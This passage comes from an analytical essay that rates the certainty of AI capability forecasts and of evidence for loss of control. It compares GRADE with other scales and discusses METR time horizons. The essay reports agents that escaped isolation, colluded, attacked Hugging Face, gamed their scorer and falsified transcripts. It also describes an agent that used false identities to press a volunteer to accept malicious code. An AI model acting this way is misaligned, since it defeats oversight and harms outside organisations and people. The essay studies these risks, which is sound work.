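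The human completion times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Rating down one level each for imprecision and risk of bias would leave the starting value at low certainty.

The doubling time for the coming year rates lower still. Past measurements could start at high, but raters would take off one level for indirectness because the measurements come from earlier models. The plausible values fall on both sides of 96 days, which justifies taking off at least one more level for imprecision. METR adds that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, so taking off a third level for risk of bias seems fair. The doubling time therefore rates very low, and so do the inputs as a whole, because the forecast is highly sensitive to the doubling time.

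The rating is already very low, the lowest level, before anyone considers whether the formula is credible. A more lenient rater might leave the doubling time at low, but would still have to take off a level because the formula assumes a constant growth rate, so the forecast would again rate very low.

It may also be hard to tell whether the forecast came true. The threshold, a working month, is ten times the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably with its January tasks, and the answer would depend on how METR counts cheating. Anyone who accepts METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol could say that AI passed the threshold in June 2026, but METR's lowest estimate for the same model is slightly below its estimate for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) describes one case in which the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and few people would count that as doing a month's work.

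METR has since added longer tasks and published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set and that others are more open-ended. Longer tasks should make long time horizons easier to measure, but changing the tasks can also change the trend. The target claim therefore needs to specify the set of tasks as well as the rule for cheating.

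Over ten years, the same formula predicts a time horizon of about 2,400 working years if the doubling time is 196 days, and 13 billion if it is 89 days. The highest of the three one-year forecasts is less than five times the lowest, but over ten years the highest is more than five million times the lowest. It is also unclear what a task of 13 billion working years would be. GRADE would rate a claim based on the ten-year forecast very low, the same as the one-year claim.

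GRADE can capture this difference with what Hultcrantz and colleagues call a "certainty range", which is the confidence interval after raters have widened or shifted it to allow for bias, indirectness and other problems. The range for the ten-year forecast would be far wider. But Hultcrantz and colleagues acknowledge that the range's exact shape is hard to determine, and raters do not normally publish it with the rating.

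### From test tasks to real work

Most people who ask about time horizons want to know about real work, so the forecast also has the second kind of indirectness, between a model's output and the decision. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. The reference times come from skilled people who are new to the task, so they know less about it than someone who does such work every day. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

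Some AI companies have published results from their own work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run models.

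These figures suggest a time horizon much shorter than 12 hours, even though OpenAI's agents reflected several more months of progress than Opus 4.6. However, the figures do not come from a fixed test. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If the tasks became harder, the success rates would understate the progress.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data should replace forecasts based on METR's tasks. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's results are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam attributes part of the gap to METR's use of people new to the task, who may take up to ten times as long as a specialist.

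A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, AI would reach any given task length later in real work than on the test, by 15 months at the fastest of METR's three doubling rates or 2.7 years at the slowest. Naam finds the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer.

Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. He estimates the time horizons of recent models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, using a rule of thumb based on the models METR has measured. An error in that rule would change the size of the gap. The title of his article is also too strong, because the charts could be right about METR's tasks, as he concedes, and still mislead people about research at OpenAI.

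Tests by outside organisations support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful.

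A claim that AI will do a month's research work by February 2027 therefore deserves a much larger reduction for indirectness than the claim about METR's tasks. Raters could take off two levels, but the rating is already very low, so it would not change.

### Shared data and missing results

Someone who collected AI forecasts could easily overestimate how much independent evidence they had. The three forecasts in the table above, for example, come from one formula with three different inputs. Brozek and colleagues warn about this kind of double counting and suggest keeping only the version with the most direct inputs. For a one-year forecast, that might be the 89-day trend, since it draws on the most recent models. But a rater who kept only that forecast would discard the two that give the opposite answer.

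Other sources overlap in less obvious ways. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so it can't confirm them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers published a model of when AI will almost fully automate AI research. That model is a simplified version of one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right.

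The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a somewhat more independent estimate. Epoch estimates that the best score rises by 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version gives 16.4. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, and METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. At these rates, a 12-hour horizon would grow to between 84 and 117 hours in a year, again less than a working month. The scores come from many tests, but the rule for converting them to time horizons depends on METR's data, so raters could count this as only partly separate evidence.

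Publication bias is also a problem. METR publishes a time horizon only after a model is public, and it warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In its report on Anthropic, METR estimated a larger acceleration than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer, unreleased models. Forecasters who rely on public models may therefore miss the latest change in the trend.

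Even that report omits much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Under the guidance on models, raters may lower certainty when they know relevant models exist but can't see them. The same reasoning applies to the evidence removed here.

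### Do AI forecasters disagree?

Published forecasts seem to differ by decades. In 2025 the leaders of the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. According to Naam, one of its forecasts was that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year. The group has since updated its forecasts. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among experts and 2047 among skilled generalist forecasters.

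These dates refer to different outcomes. The software forecast is about the length of coding tasks, and it belongs to a scenario in which AI improves unusually quickly. The institute asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both forecasts could be correct, because an AI system could complete a year-long programming task in 2027 and still be a poor lawyer or teacher for another two decades.

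The survey dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that it had arrived. Combined with the median date of 2050, this implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), so AGI is not more likely than not by that date.

Other forecasts cover further outcomes. The post on tenfold growth gives a median of three years to AGI, and OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, which is a company's target and not a neutral prediction. GRADE's inconsistency domain does not apply to the wide spread among all these dates because they are for different outcomes, as if one trial had counted strokes and another had counted broken bones.

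To find out whether forecasters really disagree, someone would have to ask them the same question. The question could be how likely it is that some model will have a 50% time horizon above 167 hours by February 2027, on a named set of METR tasks, with cheating counted as failure. If their answers still differed widely, raters could look for the cause. One forecaster might expect AI to speed up research, while another might expect spending to level off. Raters could then present the two forecasts separately, as Brozek and colleagues advise for differences that have an explanation. If raters found no explanation, they would lower the certainty rating.

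### Is "very low" the right answer?

A defender of GRADE could reply that a very low rating is correct here. The one-year forecast changes from yes to no depending on the trend chosen, the measurements are unreliable at the relevant length, and nobody knows whether growth will speed up or slow down. GRADE's wording for very low certainty, "we are very uncertain", is therefore accurate, and a higher rating would be misleading.

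Experience with short-term forecasts supports this reply. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance of exceeding about 15 hours and a 20% chance of exceeding about 40. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. A month later Opus 4.6 reached 12, and the forecaster concluded that the prediction had been too low. Raters have good reason to be cautious if a well-informed person can lose confidence in a one-year forecast within weeks.

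Some claims about future AI rate higher than very low, which makes the reply more convincing. One is that some model will have a time horizon above 24 hours on METR's tasks by February 2027. Opus 4.6 started at 12 hours, so time horizons would have to double only once in the year. Even the slowest trend gives 44 hours, and it would still reach 24 if Opus 4.6 had started at 6.6.

Weak evidence about the doubling time matters much less for this claim, because all three trends give the same answer. Brozek and colleagues allow raters to apply the cap only to inputs that could change the decision, which here means moving the result across the threshold. Raters might take off one level because the evidence comes from earlier models and another because METR can't measure time horizons above 16 hours well. That leaves low certainty, one level above the rating for the claim about a working month.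 The claim that no model will pass 2,000 hours, or a working year, by the same date could also be rated low certainty, since the fastest trend reaches about a tenth of that.

The mismatch argument goes too far if it implies that GRADE gives every claim about future systems the same rating. Raters can distinguish between claims about the same date by asking how much the trend would have to change to make each one false. They can't do this with a vague claim such as "AI will soon be able to do long tasks", because it has no threshold.

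The defence works less well for claims that GRADE does rate very low. The one-year and ten-year forecasts share that rating, although the evidence for the one-year forecast is far better. METR could narrow the interval around the starting value by timing people on all its long tasks, which would make the one-year forecast more trustworthy. But if the doubling time remained as uncertain as before, the forecast would still be rated very low, and a government that followed only the ratings would not see that the evidence had improved.

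## What happened when researchers graded the evidence for loss of control?

Nobody has observed AI permanently escaping human control, so the evidence has to come from experiments on possible causes. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 such studies on a scale they devised and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They use "plausible" to describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely".

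Their definition covers any situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when people can regain control at extreme cost or not at all. Uuk and colleagues then narrow their assessment to AI systems that seek power and resist correction, because they consider these the hardest to recover from. From published accounts of how this could happen, they took eight properties that such a system would need:

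- agency, the ability to plan and act without supervision
- autonomous replication, making and maintaining copies of itself
- goal misgeneralization, pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but is wrong elsewhere
- persuasion
- reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how its work is scored
- self-preservation, resisting being shut down
- situational awareness, knowing about itself and its circumstances and using that knowledge
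- strategic deception, creating false beliefs in order to achieve something

### From marks to verdicts

Three authors independently marked each study on construct validity, content validity (whether the test covers all the important aspects of the property) and external validity (whether the findings would hold in real use). They chose from "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided each mark. Some studies tested more than one property and received separate marks for each, which gave 25 assessments and 75 marks in all.

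Fixed rules then turned the three marks for a study into a judgment:

| Marks | Study supports the property | Study counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| At least two "reasonable", none "insufficient" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| At least two "caution", none "insufficient" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Any "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |

Another set of rules combined the studies of each property. A property is highly plausible if at least one study is highly plausible and none is even weakly implausible. It is weakly plausible if the best evidence available is weakly plausible and most of the evidence supports the property. It is speculative if every study is speculative, or if the studies for and against it roughly balance. The same rules apply in reverse to evidence against a property.

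The table gives the results, with the verdicts that Uuk and colleagues think stricter or more lenient raters might reach:

| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Verdict | Stricter | More lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2 weak, 1 speculative | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 weak | 1 weak | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
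| Goal misgeneralization | 1 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 2 weak, 1 speculative | 2 weak, 1 high | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
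| Strategic deception | 4 weak, 2 speculative | 1 weak | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

External validity was the most common weakness, and none of the 25 assessments received a "reasonable" rating for it. In one experiment on self-preservation, researchers put 16 models in a crisis where they could preserve their goals only by acting harmfully. Models often did so, but they may have been solving a puzzle or playing a role. Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers cannot responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties, so evidence about them may never get a higher rating.

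Six of the eight properties received the same verdict. Strategic deception, which had seven assessments, was rated the same as goal misgeneralization, which had one study of behaviour that may have been just inconsistent. The objection to GRADE in the mismatch argument is also that stronger and weaker evidence end up with the same rating.

### Two verdicts worked through

Pan and colleagues reported that AI systems could copy themselves without human help. Black and colleagues tested many of the separate skills involved in autonomous replication and found that models fell short. The graders gave each study "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other two kinds of validity, so they rated the first weakly plausible and the second weakly implausible. Because these ratings balance, autonomous replication is classed as speculative.

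That result depends on a debatable mark. One example of "insufficient" content validity in the scoring guide is testing autonomous replication through isolated subtasks without testing the whole process. The study by Black and colleagues closely resembles this example, but only one of the three raters marked it "insufficient". If the other two had done the same, the study would have been classed as speculative, leaving Pan and colleagues' result unopposed and the property weakly plausible.

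The two studies may be compatible, because a model could copy itself in one prepared set-up and still be unable to pay for servers or avoid detection. GRADE raters would state these as separate target claims and rate each one.

The evidence on situational awareness is mixed. Phuong and colleagues found that models failed their tests of it, and their study is the only highly rated one in the assessment, with "reasonable" ratings for both construct and content validity. Two other studies are weak evidence against models having situational awareness, two are weak evidence for it, and one is speculative because its models might have memorized the public tests they seemed to recognize.

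The property can't be rated highly implausible, because two studies weakly support it. Uuk and colleagues rate it weakly implausible because three studies count against it and only two support it. But their written rules do not clearly give this answer. Under those rules, a property is weakly implausible only when the best evidence is weakly implausible, and here the best evidence is stronger than that. The numbers of weakly plausible and weakly implausible studies are also equal, which under another rule would make the property speculative.

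Even the high rating for Phuong and colleagues is less secure than it looks. Only one of the three raters gave the study two "reasonable" marks. The other two gave it one each, for different kinds of validity. Because the raters voted on each kind separately, they reached a judgment that only one rater's marks supported. If they had voted on the overall judgment, they would have rated the study weakly implausible.

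### How much did the raters agree?

All three raters gave the same mark in 60% of cases, and at least two agreed in every case but one. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is low because 78.7% of individual marks were "caution". Two raters chosen at random agreed on about 73% of marks, but they would have agreed on about 64% by assigning the same mix of marks at random. Uuk and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by such lopsided marks, at 0.67.

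The raters agreed mostly because they nearly always chose the middle mark, which fits both figures. So there is little evidence that they could reliably tell a better study from a worse one.

The sensitivity analysis estimates how other raters would have scored the studies, but no other raters scored them. Uuk and colleagues worked out a plausible range with help from an AI system, whose output two of them reviewed. Stricter scoring would leave six properties speculative and make situational awareness *highly* implausible, which is a firmer conclusion. That can happen only if strict raters disqualify both studies in favour and leave Phuong and colleagues' "reasonable" marks unchanged.

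The lenient result for strategic deception is also odd, because the rules allow "highly plausible" only when no study counts even weakly against a property. One study counts weakly against strategic deception, and more lenient marks would not remove it. Uuk and colleagues did not test other rules for combining studies. They acknowledge that nobody can validate the rules they used, because there is no independent measure of how plausible loss of control is.

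All three raters list the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, among their affiliations, so raters with different backgrounds would be a useful check. The three also saw AI-written assessments of the studies, although the AI models did not assign marks.

### How the studies were chosen

Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence on debates about AI safety and did not attempt an exhaustive search. They looked through existing surveys and searched online until August 2025. They mostly left out blog posts, studies of a single model, and papers that did not discuss loss of control. They argue that a keyword search would have worked badly because much of the research consists of preprints and reports without standard index terms.

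Influential studies tend to have striking results, so the selection probably favours evidence for the properties. Uuk and colleagues reply that this strengthens their main finding, since even a favourable selection produced only weak plausibility. That answers anyone who thinks the rating is too low, but adding the missing negative studies could still lower it. For goal misgeneralization, one new study rated weakly implausible would make the property speculative.

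The researchers also rated each property separately, although an AI system that can both deceive people and copy itself may be more dangerous than either ability alone would suggest. The overall phrase "weakly plausible" summarizes these separate verdicts without calculating how the properties would combine.

### What the scale shares with GRADE

The scale comes from Salaudeen and colleagues' validity framework, but it shares several features with GRADE. Raters judge the evidence for each property separately, give explicit reasons and keep the quality of evidence separate from probability.

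| Part of GRADE | In Uuk and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|
| A claim with a threshold | Dropped |
| Risk of bias | Partly kept, in questions about testers' choices, elicitation and evaluation awareness |
| Indirectness | Partly kept, as external validity |
| Inconsistency | Kept, as a rule for studies that point in opposite directions |
| Imprecision | Dropped |
| Publication bias | Discussed as a limitation, but not rated |
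| Reasons to raise a rating | Dropped |
| No separate domain for construct or content validity | Both added |
| No direction in the rating itself | Direction added, as "plausible" or "implausible" |

Without a rating for imprecision, the size of a study hardly matters, and more studies do not strengthen the evidence as they do when reviewers pool clinical trials. Without a threshold, a rare behaviour can count in the same way as a common one. In a study of reward hacking, Denison and colleagues trained models in settings that were progressively easier to cheat in. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their rewards, which they had never practised, but less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the behaviour can occur and that further training did not remove it, but it would be poor evidence that models do it often. The single label "weakly plausible" does not distinguish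 the two claims.

The two methods can also rank the same faults in opposite orders. Suppose "caution" corresponds roughly to a serious problem in GRADE, which lowers the rating by one level, and "insufficient" to a very serious one, which lowers it by two. Three serious problems would take evidence from high to very low, while one very serious problem would take it only to low. On Uuk and colleagues' scale, a study with three "caution" marks is rated weak, but a study with a single "insufficient" is rated speculative, whatever its other marks.

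### Did anyone rate the distance to future systems?

Uuk and colleagues want to know whether near-future models will have these properties. Their example of a claim is "Near-future AI is capable of situational awareness." All the evidence comes from models that existed by mid-2025, so GRADE raters would ask how different the next models could be from these and consider lowering the rating for indirectness.

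The scoring guide in Appendix A.1 has no item for how the models studied compare with later ones. Under external validity, raters consider whether a study covered several kinds of model, used realistic conditions and appropriate prompts, and dealt with evaluation awareness. The closest item covers whether the sample of "model families, sizes, or versions" was representative. A study of an obsolete model could therefore earn the same mark as a study of the newest. Uuk and colleagues warn in their text that findings from today's language models may not carry over to systems with different designs, but this warning does not change any mark.

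The omission matters little for claims that AI can do something. If a 2025 model deceived its testers, AI is capable of deception, and later models are unlikely to change that. It matters much more for negative findings, because a model's failure on a test in 2024 is weak evidence about a more capable model in 2026. Two of the verdicts rely on negative findings, and an item for distance could have changed both. Situational awareness might have moved from weakly implausible to speculative, and autonomous replication from speculative to weakly plausible.

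Uuk and colleagues caution that the systems they assessed are now a generation behind the best ones, and they call their results a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk. Newer evidence had already emerged by the time they published.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

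METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were, by mistake, impossible. They were looking for ways to fool the program that scored their work, and they seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how that program worked. Some recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

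A rater would want to record several faults in METR's evidence. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and clinical checklists have no item for tampering by a study's subjects.

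These faults could distort a count of messages or an account of motives, but OpenAI confirms that the attack happened. The attack shows that AI agents can evade isolation, cooperate on a large scale without permission and attack an outside organization that nobody told them to attack. Uuk and colleagues had been unsure whether reward hacking would appear outside experiments designed to provoke it, but here it appeared in a company's routine testing.

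Their scoring guide could still rate this evidence poorly. A single scenario or highly unrepresentative conditions are grounds for an "insufficient" mark on external validity, and one such mark makes the evidence speculative. A lenient rater might withhold that mark because several models took part. But a scale that could rate a confirmed attack on a real company as speculative does not suit existence claims, for the same reason that GRADE does not suit the discovery of the OpenBSD flaw.

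The attack did not amount to loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, since it ended within days and people remained able to stop the agents. It also gives little idea of how often such attacks happen. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000, and 0.8% if it launched 90,000. Either percentage would mislead, because the agents recruited and directed each other and so were not 700 independent cases. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, METR found that an agent had received work that originated with one coordinator.

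The conditions were also unusual. The models had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, and its agents also accessed other outside systems.

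Researchers would need to find the cause of the result to know how far it applies to other models. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents, including into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. If a training run did reinforce it, the evidence would be less direct for models trained differently.

### Ten runs in 122

Another incident in the same month came from a sample of 122 test runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a security challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs, against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to approve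 it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Scientific American reports that AISI considers this the clearest example it has seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The claim that such behaviour exists is therefore strong, although AISI cannot yet tell how far the agent understood that its actions were real.

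Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. AISI gives no interval, but a standard one for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 10/122, *n* = 122 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5% to 14.4%. A GRADE rater could use it to judge a claim such as "agents act outside their permitted scope in more than 2% of runs like these". The interval supports that claim because it lies entirely above 2%, but it would not support a claim of more than 10%.

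The qualifier "runs like these" matters because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI adds that the instructions named certain systems as out of bounds but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

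The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | See below |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, and Mythos 5 had misbehaved at the same rate, about 26 runs would have been bad instead of 10. The 8.2% is therefore specific to AISI's mix of models, and GRADE raters would rate each model separately.

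All of these intervals assume that the runs were independent, but the runs were not. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs held only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval for the overall rate would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%. AISI also ended all the runs when it discovered the problem, and any still going might have produced more unsanctioned actions.

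*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) records details of this kind for many evaluations, including what counts as one attempt, how large a budget the agent had and whether the attempt was cut short. Unlike GRADE, it grades sources by the auditor's access to them. "High" means that the auditor read the original report, and "low" means that only press or blog coverage exists. An original report on a tiny, badly designed test could therefore earn the top grade. Combining these grades with those of Uuk and colleagues would mix access to a document with the quality of the evidence in it.

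### What do zero events show?

The five other models produced no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but their true rate may not be zero. If an event has probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with seeing nothing:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 44 runs the limit is 6.6%. If these models misbehaved in one run out of 16, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 44 runs would be only about 6%, but at one run out of 50 it would be about 41%. The limit applies only to the five models as a group, since each model had fewer runs.

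Ruling out rare events takes far more testing. If the behaviour had appeared in none of the 122 runs, the upper limit would still have been 2.4%. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about an 89% chance of not appearing in 122 runs. To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 runs, testers would need about 30,000 runs without seeing it. At that rate, a model used for ten million tasks could still misbehave up to 1,000 times.

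Simulations can supply such numbers. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a type of misbehaviour never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, and the monitoring would have caught it, testers could put its rate below about one in 18,000 on similar tasks. But OpenAI warns that evaluation awareness limits what its results show, and running more simulated tasks would not fix that.

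## How do other certainty scales handle claims about the future?

Neither GRADE nor the scale Uuk and colleagues devised gives the probability that a forecast will come true. Climate scientists, risk analysts and safety engineers also make claims about things nobody has observed, and each field has its own way of expressing certainty.

The methods can be compared using the forecast that some AI model will have a 50% time horizon above 167 hours (one working month) by February 2027. The forecast's certainty under GRADE was very low. No source has rated it by the other methods, so the ratings below are illustrations.

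### The IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors to start by rating the evidence and agreement for each finding. They rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as low, medium or high. Theory, models and expert judgement count as evidence alongside data, so a finding does not need a measured outcome.

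Authors use these judgements to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence increases with more evidence and more agreement, but no formula sets the level, and two teams could rate the same combination differently.

Confidence is not a probability. Authors express probabilities on a separate likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
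| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A likelihood can come from statistics, models or a survey of experts, but authors may not attach one to every finding. What they may state depends on what they know:

- If they understand the processes poorly or cannot measure the quantity, they describe the evidence and agreement and give no confidence level.
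- If they know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they give a confidence level where possible.
- If they can give a range, they add a likelihood for it where possible.
- If they can determine a probability, they state it, and their confidence should be high or very high.

Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors leave out the confidence level when it is high or very high, so a likelihood that appears alone implies good evidence. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when the likelihood is unknown.

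Some of the other rules would suit AI hazards. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact, with no qualifier. This rule would suit the discovery of the OpenBSD flaw, whose certainty a GRADE rater might have rated very low. When one finding depends on another, authors are to consider rating them separately. For example, assessors could have high confidence that people would struggle to shut down an AI system that copies itself and avoids detection, but low confidence that such a system will exist by 2030.

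An author following this guidance would probably call the evidence for the working-month claim limited, because evidence is most robust when it comes from several independent lines and most of this evidence comes from METR. Agreement is low, because only the trend since 2024 leads to more than 167 hours. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two terms, so the published rating would be "limited evidence, low agreement".

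This is more informative than "very low" because it distinguishes a shortage of evidence from a conflict between forecasts. However, a forecast of what the time horizon will be in ten years would be described in the same words. The claim that some model will pass 24 hours by February 2027 would rate higher. All three trends support it, so agreement is high, and authors might assign medium confidence.

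That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three trends use METR's measurements and a fault in its tasks could affect them all. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an assessment before the group discussion. This reduces social pressure but can't correct an error in data that everyone uses.

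### Do authors and readers use the terms as intended?

The IPCC wrote the 2010 guidance partly because its three working groups had used different scales in the previous assessment. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), Working Group I, which covers physical science, mostly used likelihood; Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, combined likelihood with confidence; and Working Group III, which covers ways to limit climate change, used a qualitative approach.

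*Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) notes criticism that authors applied the guidance inconsistently in the next assessment, and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear. The IPCC had not updated the guidance by then. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) argues that no single interpretation, whether as frequencies or as degrees of belief, fits all the IPCC's likelihoods. Two findings marked "likely" may therefore involve different kinds of probability.

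Readers often misunderstand the intended meaning too. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probability each one conveyed. According to DeSmog, a climate news site, three quarters took "very likely" to mean less than 90%, and nearly half took it to mean less than 66%. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the average estimate in Budescu's research as 62%.

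FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* describes a larger study of 10,000 people in 24 countries. Only 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and the share rose to 40% when people also saw the numbers. Most people underestimated the high probabilities and overestimated the low ones.

The format that helped gave the number beside the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu (2016) adds that it helped readers tell the terms apart. Even so, most people gave figures outside the IPCC's ranges. Budescu, quoted by Verma, Howgego and Padma in an article for the news site SciDev.Net, explains that some respondents may have let their own beliefs about the events affect their answers.

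The same could happen with AI hazards, about which many readers already have firm opinions. If assessors call a catastrophe "very unlikely", readers may imagine a probability well above 10%. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that people interpret likelihood terms differently depending on how serious the consequences seem.

*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb, Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing IPCC confidence statements on systematic reviews, which would bring IPCC practice closer to GRADE. It also offers interim steps for topics that lack such reviews. The approach should make ratings easier to trace, but a systematic review would add little to a forecast that depends on one organisation's measurements.

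### Strength of knowledge

The same probability can rest on very different amounts of knowledge. The chance of two heads in two coin tosses is 25%, and a forecaster might also give 25% for a technical breakthrough while knowing far less about it. Terje Aven and other risk scientists therefore recommend that analysts report, alongside a probability, the strength of the knowledge behind it, usually as strong, moderate or weak.

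*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI evaluation. Knowledge is rated weak if, for example, analysts had to make strong simplifying assumptions or had only limited or unreliable data. Analysts may use sound methods and still receive a weak rating because there is little evidence on their subject.

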